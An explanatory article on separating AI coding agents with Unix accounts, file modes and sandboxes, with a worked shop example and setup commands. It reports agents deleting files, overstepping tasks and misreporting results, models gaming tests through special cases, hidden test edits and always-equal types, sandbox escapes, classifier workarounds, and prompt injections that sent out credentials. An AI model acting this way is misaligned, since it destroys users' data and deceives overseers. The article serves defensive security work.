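# Trust boundaries between AI agents enforced by file paths, permissions and sandboxes

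## What a trust boundary between AI components is

In computer security, a trust boundary is a line between parts of a system across which one part may read, change or direct another only in specified ways. An *agent* is a language model that acts in a loop by calling tools such as a file editor or a shell, and a *component* is any agent or ordinary program in the system that reads, writes or runs files. When several components share a machine, trust boundaries determine which of them may edit a test, read a password or replace a script that another will run. Operating systems have used accounts and file permissions to separate the users of shared machines since the 1960s, and the same methods can separate agents.

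Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program whose tests fail, and tells it not to change anything in the `tests` folder, because editing a test is often the quickest way to make it pass. The agent will probably comply. But if the instruction drops out of the model's context during a long session, or the agent mistakes a comment in a file for a newer instruction, it may edit the tests. Nothing would block the edit, and the developer may not notice it.

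Now the developer starts the same agent with the same instruction under a separate account, `coder`. The developer's account, `dev`, owns the test files, and their permissions let other accounts read them but not write to them. The agent can still try to edit a test file, but the kernel (the core of the operating system, which handles every file operation) returns the error "Permission denied" and leaves the file unchanged.

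The instruction alone is a *convention*, a boundary that holds only while the component it restricts follows the rule. The account and the permissions together make an *enforced boundary*, which something outside the component applies whatever the component tries to do. When the model runs as `coder`, the tests no longer depend on its reliability, which is the same as before.

Requiring approval is another kind of control. The UT Austin course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* distinguish what an agent can access from when it must stop and ask a person. If the person approves every request, the agent can access everything, even though it asks often.

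### From model output to file operation

A language model produces text and cannot open a file itself. A program around it, called the *harness*, carries out the tool calls in that text. Claude Code and Codex CLI are examples. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions, any stored memory and the user's request, passes it to the model and parses the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. This repeats until the task ends or the loop reaches its step limit.

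Suppose the tool call contains a shell command that runs the tests. The harness is a process, meaning a running program, and it starts a shell as a child process. The shell starts the test runner, which requests access to files from the kernel. The kernel allows or denies each request based on the account the process runs under, the file and the requested operation, regardless of anything in the conversation.

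According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, a child process gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs. When a developer starts the harness from a terminal, it therefore runs as `dev`, and so does every shell it opens and every program those shells run. By default the agent can do whatever the developer can, including reading the private SSH keys, editing the developer's shell start-up file and deleting an unrelated project. If the developer can become administrator without typing a password, the agent can too.

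*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares running an agent under the developer's account to running at ring 0, the processor's most privileged mode. The comparison is fair within the account but a little strong overall, since the kernel still limits the agent to the developer's own rights, and a sandbox around the harness can narrow them further. This access matters most when several agents share an account. File permissions can't separate them, so each can rewrite the others' code, notes and instruction files. User IDs also determine which processes a process may send signals to, so one agent can normally stop another.

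### Unix permissions

Every file on a Unix system has an owner, usually the account that created it, and a group. Its permissions come in three sets, for the owner, for members of the group and for everyone else, and each set can grant reading, writing and executing. These mean different things on files and on directories, as GNU's *Structure of File Mode Bits* explains:

| Permission | Octal value | On a file | On a directory |
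|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 4 | Read the contents | List the names in it |
| Write | 2 | Change the contents | Create and remove files in it |
| Execute | 1 | Run it as a program | Reach the files in it ("search") |

Administrators usually write the three sets as three octal digits, each the sum of the permission values in its set. GNU's *Numeric Modes* gives the example 664, which lets the owner and the group read and write (4 + 2) and everyone else only read. The test files in the opening case could have mode 644, so that only `dev` can write to them. The `tests` directory could have mode 755, which lets other accounts list it and reach its files but not add or remove any.

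Only one set of permissions applies to a given process. The kernel uses the owner's digit if the process runs under the owner's account, the group's digit if it doesn't but belongs to the group, and the last digit otherwise. Belonging to a group can therefore reduce a process's access. For example, mode 604 denies all access to members of the file's group but lets other users read the file.

Removing or renaming a file changes the directory that holds it, so it depends on write permission for that directory, not on the file's own mode. Suppose `coder` owns the project directory that contains `tests`. The agent cannot edit the tests, but it can rename the `tests` directory and create a new one with easier tests. For the boundary to hold, `dev` must also own the project directory, and `coder` must not be able to write to it. In shared directories such as `/tmp`, the sticky bit lets ordinary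 users remove or rename a file only if they own the file or the directory.

The kernel finds a file by following its path one name at a time, as the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes. For `/srv/shop/tests/test_cart.py`, it starts at the root directory, looks up `srv`, then `shop` inside `srv`, and so on. A path without a leading slash starts from the process's current directory, and `..` leads one level up. The process needs search permission on every directory along the way. Without it, the lookup fails, even if the file's own mode would allow access. `dev` can therefore close off a whole directory tree by removing other accounts' search permission on the top directory.

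Some of the names in a path may be symbolic links, which are small files that hold another path. When the kernel reaches one, it resolves that other path and continues from there, following at most 40 links for one pathname. In an example from the Texas slides, `/repo/exports/latest` appears to be inside `/repo` but links to `/private/payroll`. A program that only checks whether the path starts with `/repo` would let the request through. The kernel applies the permissions of the payroll file itself, so the link gives `coder` no new access. Links cause harm when a program with more rights follows one that an agent has planted.

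File permissions do not contain an agent that runs as root, the administrator's account, because the kernel skips nearly all permission checks for that account.

### Anderson's three conditions

The theory predates Unix's wide use. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported on the US Air Force's problem of letting people with different security clearances share one computer. A barrier around the machine does not protect it from someone with legitimate access who writes and runs programs on it, and an agent with a shell has the same kind of access.

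Anderson's panel proposed the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can take the form of an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. The mechanism that does the checking must meet three conditions.

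1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every access goes through it. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two conditions themselves.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but input and output went through a supervisor program that mostly ran with that check turned off. Even if the supervisor was treated as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify, and testers had already broken in more than once.

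The instruction about the `tests` folder does worse than GCOS III because it meets none of the conditions. Li and colleagues conclude the same about prompt rules in general. File accesses don't pass through the instruction, and the harness executes the model's tool call whether or not the instruction influenced it. The instruction is also open to tampering, because it shares the model's input with every file, web page and tool result that the agent reads, and text in any of these can override it (an attack called *prompt injection*). If the instruction is in a file inside the project, the agent may even be able to edit it. The instruction can't be verified either, because its effect depends on a neural network, and nobody can check such a network's behaviour over all the inputs it might receive.

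Even if a well-trained model keeps such rules nearly always, an attacker can exploit the exceptions. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* with a hypothetical monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time. If attempts were independent, a hundred of them would have about a 63% chance of getting past such a monitor at least once, and an attacker who searches for wordings that work does better than that. Training does help. Li and colleagues judge that methods that teach models to rank instructions by source partly meet the bypass condition but don't meet the other two.

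Moving the check out of the prompt is necessary but not sufficient, because a check inside one tool of the harness doesn't restrict the other tools. Permission checks in the kernel cover every tool, and a process without administrator rights cannot alter them. But the kernel fails the third condition, verifiability, because Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, which makes it far too large to meet the standard that GCOS III failed. Li and colleagues still mark host sandboxes, which rely on the kernel, as verifiable, but they ask only whether somebody can check the policy in advance. This requirement is weaker than Anderson's, but it is reasonable for a person setting up a boundary, who can read a list of owners and modes in an afternoon but has to trust the kernel.

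### Three design principles

Anderson's conditions apply to the mechanism. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, is the usual starting point for deciding what the mechanism should allow. It offers eight design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Three of them matter most for agents.

*Least privilege* means giving each program and user only the rights their job requires. Its main use is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also narrows the search for the cause. For example, if only `dev` can write to the tests, an unexplained change to a test did not come from a process running as `coder`.

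*Fail-safe defaults* means starting from no access and listing what to permit, rather than from full access and listing what to forbid. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to permit a directory the agent needs, the agent's task fails and someone investigates the same day, whereas forgetting to forbid a directory produces no error.

*Complete mediation*, the design principle that matches Anderson's second condition, requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Linux relies on earlier checks to a small extent. On a local disk, it checks a file's permissions when a process opens the file, but not again at each write. Anyone who tightens permissions while an agent is running should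 restart the agent, because it may still have files open from before the change.

Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that many commercial systems of 1975 had features that made accidents unlikely but did nothing against a determined user, and they refused to call these features security. An instruction in a prompt likewise prevents only mistakes. It is still useful because it keeps the agent from trying things that would fail and can express wishes that permissions cannot.

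### Who can change the permissions

Suppose the developer skips the separate account, runs the agent as `dev`, and sets the test files to mode 444, so that nobody may write to them. An edit now fails with "Permission denied", as it did in the opening case. But the agent can run `chmod u+w` on the file and try again. According to the Linux manual's *chmod(2)* page, a process may change a file's mode if it runs under the owner's account or has administrator privileges. Here the agent runs under the owner's account, so the read-only mode is only a convention, which protects the files as long as the agent doesn't change the mode.

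Controls of this kind are *discretionary*, which in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary means that the creator of an object may change them. All ordinary Unix permissions are discretionary. They still enforce a boundary in the opening case, because the power to change them belongs to `dev` and the agent runs as `coder`. `coder` also cannot make itself the owner, because only a privileged process may change a file's owner, according to the Linux manual's *chown(2)*.

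*Mandatory* access control takes the decision away from owners. Under SELinux, a security extension of Linux, an administrator writes a policy for what each kind of process may do to each kind of file, and the kernel enforces it in addition to the ordinary permissions, even for a file's owner. There are two simpler ways to get a similar effect without a system-wide policy. An administrator can mark a file immutable, so that writes to it fail even if its mode allows them, or put the files on a read-only filesystem. Either method is useful when an agent has to run under the account that owns the files it must not change.

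Saltzer and Schroeder express the general problem as a question about a user named O'Hara: is there any way that O'Hara could access file X? Answering it requires checking O'Hara's permissions on X, whether O'Hara can change those permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. Among agents, the chain can run through a second agent. For example, a reviewing agent's account might own the tests, and `coder` might be able to send that agent messages. If a message persuades the reviewer to run `chmod` to give `coder` write access, `coder` can change the tests even though the kernel has applied every permission correctly.

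## How well agents keep a rule that nothing enforces

Giving an agent a separate account takes more setup than writing a one-sentence instruction, and it causes some inconvenience afterwards. Whether it is worth the trouble depends on how often agents break instructions and what happens when they do. Published figures for unwanted conduct range from fewer than 1 in 10,000 model replies to 24 out of 25 runs. The rate depends a lot on the model, but also on whether the rule blocks the task and whether an attacker wrote some of the text the agent reads.

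### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports came from GitHub issues (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's database of security flaws, the National Vulnerability Database (11). They date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses: Claude Code (97), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32), Copilot (28) and eight others (35). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

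The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (demonstrated attacks) and 83 as weaknesses (flaws without demonstrated harm).

The figures on harm come from the 207 incidents and exploits and exclude unknown values. The agent overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project directory in 42%. All of the lost data was unrecoverable in 23%, and part of it was in 17%. Another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. Most users (83%) noticed at once, but 10% noticed only later and 8% not at all. In 68% of cases the agent carried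 on as if nothing had happened, in 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, for example by making up test results.

The researchers then sorted the causes in all 290 reports by whether they lay with the model, the harness or the user. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap:

| Where the cause lay | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Model (168)** | Wrong action | 130 |
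| | – pursued the wrong goal | 76 |
| | – went beyond the task | 50 |
| | – used a tool incorrectly | 27 |
| | Instructions not followed | 56 |
| | – ignored | 38 |
| | – lost from the context | 28 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
| **Harness (218)** | Failure of a safeguard | 147 |
| | – shell command bypassed the rules for built-in tools | 77 |
| | – filter checked a command's text and missed its effect | 52 |
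| | – sandbox too strict for the work or too loose to prevent the harm | 41 |
| | Fixed policy that did not suit the task | 130 |
| **User (105)** | Approved all actions automatically ("YOLO mode") | 80 |
| | Approved a prompt that did not show the command's effect | 31 |

The 38 ignored instructions and the 28 lost ones need different remedies. An agent that ignores a rule still has it in its input. One agent explained that it gets absorbed in the problem and skips checking the rules. A better model may ignore rules less often. A rule gets lost when a session outgrows the model's context and the harness replaces older messages with a summary that omits the rule. As Zhong and colleagues point out, a better model alone can't fix this, because the rule is no longer in its input. A rule in the standing instructions, which the harness puts into every prompt, should survive longer than one the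 user typed an hour ago.

These counts don't give failure rates, because people rarely report sessions that went well and nobody knows how many there were over the same two years. Comparing the causes is more useful. Wrong actions appear in more than twice as many reports as unfollowed instructions, and often the user had no reason to write a rule against them. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell expands an unquoted `~` to that directory. Running the agent under an account without write access to the home directory would have prevented this, even though nobody had foreseen it. Zhong and colleagues later built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

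### When a rule blocks the task

Measuring how often agents break a rule requires an experiment in which breaking it helps them succeed. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built one, *ImpossibleBench*, from two existing collections of programming tasks. It uses 103 single-function problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench, with the tests altered to contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a test might require `f(2)` to equal 5 when the specification implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both values.

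The prompt told the model to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. The tests had been altered to contradict the specification, so a correct program had to fail them, and any pass meant that the model had cheated. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that both the original correct fix and an empty one failed the altered tests.

GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. These rates come from the strictest of several prompts. The models had full access to the tests and up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure. Averaged over all models, this feedback raised cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

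The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models cheated on the simpler tasks. The researchers compared four prompts, all of which told the model in capitals not to modify the tests. The loosest also asked it to pass all tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, and not to shape the code to fit the tests. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest, and OpenAI's o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%.

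The loose prompts prohibited editing the tests, which the models could not have done anyway because they had no tools in this comparison. A model could obey those prompts exactly and still write code that gave the wrong answer for the one input in the test.

The SWE-bench tasks are closer to ordinary agent work, because the models had a shell and a text editor. On these the researchers compared the stricter prompt with other measures:

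| Measure | Effect on cheating | Effect on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5 from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | Not reported for these tasks |
| Option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, much less change for Opus 4.1 | Small loss |
| Read-only tests | Prevented cheating by editing tests, but not by other methods | Better than with hidden tests |
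| Hidden tests | Fell almost to zero | Clear loss |

In the read-only condition, the researchers restored the original tests before scoring, so edits had no effect on the score. They did not use file permissions. This helped most with models such as Opus 4.1. When the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting tasks, they edited tests more than 79% of the time.

GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, and making the tests read-only did not stop methods other than editing the tests. The simplest is a special case, such as a line in a prime-number function that returns "false" for 7 because the altered test expects it. In one task, GPT-5 defined a type of value that compares as equal to any string, so that two contradictory tests both passed. Other solutions counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer on the second call. These tricks are all in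 the program's own code, which the agent must be able to edit, so restricting write access to the `tests` folder can't prevent them. Hiding the tests prevents them, because a model can't fit its code to a value it has never seen. But the models then solved fewer of the normal tasks, probably because tests are also a legitimate way to find out what the code should do.

All of these rates were measured on tasks with no honest solution. Most tests in a real project are correct, so the overall cheating rate should be far lower. However, a developer usually doesn't know in advance which tests are wrong.

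### The effect of one added sentence

Newer models respond better to a plain prohibition. All Things How reports that in Anthropic's tests with impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both cheated 45% of the time by default. A prompt telling them not to cheat reduced the rate to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 12.5% for Opus 4.7.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench in November 2026 with the Claude 5.5 models, this time giving them a shell and write access to the tests. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5, the strongest model, on 5 of 180 (2.8%), and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). Every counted cheat was a special case in the code, and all were on one-off tasks, because a special case cannot satisfy two contradictory tests.

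Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's prompt and ran the same 60 one-off tasks again:

| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript (shortened) | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work and test results (shortened) | 6 of 60 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 of 60 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 of 60 |

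The sentences did no measurable harm to honest work. Sonnet passed 28 or 29 of 30 unaltered tasks with each sentence and 29 without any, although a sample of 30 can only rule out a large loss. When Ghosh reran the comparison side by side, the notice about recording again reduced cheating, from 24 cases to 6.

The models may only need to be told which shortcut the user objects to, though the experiment can't separate this from an expectation of being checked. The strongest sentence doesn't mention an observer. Ghosh also gave Sonnet a second shell and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks in that condition and never used the second shell to write the cheat.

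A result of 1 in 60 is still uncertain, because the usual 95% interval runs up to about 9%, and Ghosh tested these sentences on small tasks and mainly on one model. The sentence also covers only the act it names. In three runs, one of them under the sentence against special cases, Sonnet disabled the impossible test, ran the tests and restored the file in its next call. The final files showed no trace of the edits, but Ghosh found them in a log kept outside the sandbox. The agent could not alter that log, though it could have altered its own transcript. Read-only permissions would have blocked all three edits.

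The models typically cheated at their fourth turn, but in 16 of 55 cases they did so in the first version of the code, before any test had run. A warning that appears only after several failures would come too late in these cases. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case all 55 times. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus didn't mention it in any of their 52 cases.

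### Approval prompts and classifiers

Many harnesses back up the instruction by asking the user to approve risky actions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone proves little, because most requests are harmless.

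The August article also describes a more direct test, in which researchers replaced one permission prompt in a coding study with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would, but the decline in refusals fits the common complaint that people stop reading the prompts.

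Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, uses a second model as a classifier to approve or block actions. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In May Anthropic had reported that it blocked 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user allowed. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that figure comes from 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

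*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a much worse result using requests that deliberately left the permitted scope unclear, such as a request to clean up branches. According to the breakdown in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%). This was partly because auto mode allows edits inside the project without consulting the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of those it checked. It works well on commands that look dangerous, but badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. Auto mode is a better check than a tired user, but it is not reliable enough to serve as a boundary.

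### Repeated attempts

A deliberate attacker can try many times. Anthropic reported that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, prompt injections by an attacker who could adapt succeeded against Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time within 100 attempts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

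1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The measured figure is lower. Rounding may explain part of the gap, since a true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%. But other Claude models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* has figures for an older model, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes some for two newer ones:

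| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every attempt and that earlier failures carry no information about later attempts. But some situations are easier to attack than others. Suppose an attempt has a 1.25% chance of success in 8 of every 100 situations and no chance in the other 92. The average is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts in each situation, the attacker has succeeded in about 72% of the 8 vulnerable situations, which is 5.7% of the total. The formula wrongly counts repeated attempts in the other 92 as fresh chances.

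The actual value can be higher than the formula gives, however, because an attacker who learns from each failure raises *p* with later attempts. Attempts are also closer to independent when an attacker sends the same text to many unrelated users instead of repeatedly trying one target.

The same arithmetic applies when there is no attacker. Suppose an agent breaks a rule by accident in 1 of 1,000 sessions, and a team runs 100 sessions a day. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 9.5% on any given day and about 86% over 20 working days.

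An average also doesn't show the situations in which the model has almost no resistance. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the file holding the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt.

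Claude was following an instruction from the user, whom it is supposed to obey. Its training against prompt injection did not apply, because that training teaches it to distrust instructions in files and web pages. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. It concludes that the only reliable defences were to keep the agent from reading the credentials file and to block the outgoing request.

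### When an instruction is enough

Training has made agents follow instructions far more reliably than the 2025 results suggest. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier models, so it may behave differently in real work.

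Low rates also occur in real work. Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, always to finish the user's task. In the August evaluation of auto mode, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three current Claude models, although the attackers had prepared them against an older model.

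Instructions are also the only way to get much of what a developer wants, because file permissions cannot express rules such as "keep the change small", "ask before adding a library" or "do not special-case the tests". If the agent breaks one of these rules, the developer sees it in the list of changes and can undo it with version control, so even a failure rate of several percent does little harm.

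The experiments suggest that unenforced instructions work better when they name the exact shortcut to avoid, let the agent stop and report that the task can't be done, and appear in the prompt before work begins. Asking the agent for a final report on what it changed and why takes one more turn.

An instruction alone is not enough when a single breach would be serious and permanent. At a breach rate of 0.01%, a company whose agents produce a million completions a month should expect up to 100 breaches a month. Untidy edits would matter little, but if an agent published a password, replacing it would not undo whatever somebody had already done with it. The agent's account should therefore not be able to read that password, however well the model behaves.

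The `tests` folder lies between these cases. A bad edit can be undone, but it removes the evidence that something is wrong, and the developer may not look. Making the folder read-only for `coder` takes a few minutes and prevents such edits. The sentence against special cases is still necessary, because the agent must be able to write the code that the tests check.

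## Deciding who may read, write and run what, and setting the permissions

Protecting one folder from one agent takes a single decision. With several agents, someone has to decide about each agent and each directory, and two permissions that look harmless can combine to open a route between components that should be separate. Suppose an online shop uses four components to turn customers' messages into changes to its website:

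- The *reader* collects outside text, such as emails and bug reports, and saves it in `inbox`.
- The *coder* reads the inbox and changes the website's program in `src`.
- The *grader* runs the tests in `tests` on the program and writes the results to `verdicts`.
- The *publisher* copies code that has passed to the website. It keeps the deployment key, which the web server requires for any change, in `release`.

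All five directories are in `/srv/shop`. The reader and the coder are agents, while the grader and the publisher can be agents or ordinary scripts. The developer, `dev`, writes the tests.

### The access matrix

An access matrix is a good way to record the decisions before changing any permissions. Every cell starts empty, and the developer fills it only if the component could not do its job without that access:

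| | `inbox` | `src` | `tests` | `verdicts` | `release` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader** | read, write | – | – | – | – |
| **Coder** | read | read, write, run | read, run | – | – |
| **Grader** | – | read, run | read, run | read, write | – |
| **Publisher** | – | read | – | read | read, write, run |

No component can write to `tests`, because only `dev` changes the tests. The coder can run them, so it can find out what fails without reading `verdicts`.

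Removing a script's execute permission doesn't stop a component that can read the script from running it. The kernel requires execute permission when a process starts a file directly as a program. But when the grader runs `python3 src/cart.py`, the program it starts is Python, which only needs to read `cart.py`.

The matrix gives each component the rights for its whole job, which is more than any one task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent, unlike a phone app, has no fixed purpose, so a developer can't work out its permissions in advance. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing code, and then to summarise the same issue. Only the comment requires write access. Permissions are hard to adjust safely between tasks because the agent's context may by then contain untrusted text, and the paper leaves this as an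 open research problem. Fixed permissions can fit each task more closely if the work is divided among components with narrow jobs.

### Counting who can influence whom

One component can directly influence another if it can write something the other reads or runs. To find all such pairs, the developer goes through each directory's column in the matrix and pairs every component that can write to that directory with every other component that can read or run its contents.

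Four components form 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs. If they all run under one account, each can write everything that the others read, so all 12 pairs are direct. The matrix above leaves four:

| Directory | Can write | Others that read or run it | Direct influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `inbox` | Reader | Coder | Reader → coder |
| `src` | Coder | Grader, publisher | Coder → grader, coder → publisher |
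| `tests` | Only `dev` | Coder, grader | None between components |
| `verdicts` | Grader | Publisher | Grader → publisher |
| `release` | Publisher | None | None |

Influence can also pass along a chain. The reader can't write to anything the publisher reads, but it can influence the coder, and the coder can influence the publisher. Counting these chains adds reader → grader and reader → publisher, for a total of six pairs. The six pairs in the opposite direction are gone, so a faulty publisher, for example, can't affect the code, the verdicts or the inbox.

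Outside text can still reach the publisher through the code, even if the matrix allows every file access along the way. Suppose a customer's message includes a note to "the coding assistant" that the payment provider now requires a copy of every order at a certain address. The coder adds a line to `cart.py` that sends the copies. The tests check only prices and totals, so the grader records a pass, and the publisher puts the code on the website.

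The permissions restrict what the message can achieve. A coder that follows it can't read the deployment key, weaken a test or write its own verdict, and any change it makes has to go through `src`, where `dev` can review it before release. `dev` could cut the route completely by reading the messages and writing the coder's tasks by hand. That would leave only three pairs, but it would remove much of the automation.

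One extra permission can also bring back many of the pairs. If the coder may read `verdicts`, the grader can influence the coder and the total rises from six to seven, which better error reports may justify. But if the publisher may write its deployment log to `inbox`, so that the reader can tell customers about the change, influence can travel in a loop through all the agents. All 12 pairs then return, although only six are direct.

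The kernel checks one access at a time, so ordinary permissions can't express a rule such as "nothing derived from `inbox` may reach `release`". *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that can. An administrator labels each agent, tool and database. SEAgent records how information flows between them and blocks an action, or asks the user about it, if the flow leading to it breaks a policy. None of the benchmark attacks tried against SEAgent succeeded, and agents completed as many tasks as they did without protection. However, the design assumes that the tools are trustworthy, which is doubtful for a shell that runs whatever the coder has just written.

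### Accounts, groups and modes

To put the matrix into effect, the administrator gives each component its own account, and gives each directory one account that writes to it and one group that reads it. Some harnesses already work this way. According to the UT Austin slides, the stronger of Codex's two sandboxes on Windows runs under dedicated accounts with few rights. The shop needs these settings:

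| Directory | Owner | Group | Members of the group | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `inbox` | `reader` | `inbox-readers` | `reader`, `coder` | 2750 |
| `src` | `coder` | `src-readers` | `coder`, `grader`, `publisher` | 2750 |
| `tests` | `dev` | `tests-readers` | `dev`, `coder`, `grader` | 2750 |
| `verdicts` | `grader` | `verdicts-readers` | `grader`, `publisher` | 2750 |
| `release` | `publisher` | `publisher` | `publisher` | 0700 |

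On a machine where `dev` already has an account, the administrator can create all this by running the following commands as root:

```
groupadd inbox-readers
groupadd src-readers
groupadd tests-readers
groupadd verdicts-readers

useradd -m -U -G inbox-readers reader
useradd -m -U -G inbox-readers,src-readers,tests-readers coder
useradd -m -U -G src-readers,tests-readers,verdicts-readers grader
useradd -m -U -G src-readers,verdicts-readers publisher
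usermod -aG tests-readers dev
chmod 0700 /home/reader /home/coder /home/grader /home/publisher

mkdir -p /srv/shop
cd /srv/shop
mkdir inbox src tests verdicts release
chown dev .
chown reader:inbox-readers inbox
chown coder:src-readers src
chown dev:tests-readers tests
chown grader:verdicts-readers verdicts
chown publisher:publisher release
chmod 0755 .
chmod 2750 inbox src tests verdicts
chmod 0700 release
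```

In the `useradd` lines, `-m` creates a home directory, `-U` creates a group with the same name as the account, and `-G` adds the account to existing groups. The home directories need mode 0700 because some Linux systems let every account read them by default, and a harness may keep its credentials there.

According to *chmod(1)*, the extra digit in front of the usual three sets special attributes. Files inside the shared directories should have mode 0640:

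| Digit | Applies to | Directory with mode 2750 | File with mode 0640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Special attributes | 2: new files take the directory's group | 0: none |
| Second | Owner | 7 (4 + 2 + 1): list, create, remove and reach files | 6 (4 + 2): read and change |
| Third | Group | 5 (4 + 1): list and reach files | 4: read |
| Fourth | Everyone else | 0: no access | 0: no access |

The leading 2 is the *set-group-ID bit*. It makes new files in `src` belong to the group `src-readers`, and new subdirectories get both the group and the bit, according to Debian's *inode(7)*. Without it, a file the coder creates there would normally belong to the coder's own group, `coder`. The grader isn't in that group, so it would count as "everyone else" and get no access.

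Each owner is also a member of its own directory's group. Membership gives the owner no extra access to its files, but it protects the set-group-ID bit. According to the Linux manual, the kernel removes that bit without returning an error when an ordinary user changes the mode of a directory whose group that user doesn't belong to. If `coder` were not in `src-readers`, a build tool that ran `chmod` on a subdirectory could make files created there later unreadable to the grader.

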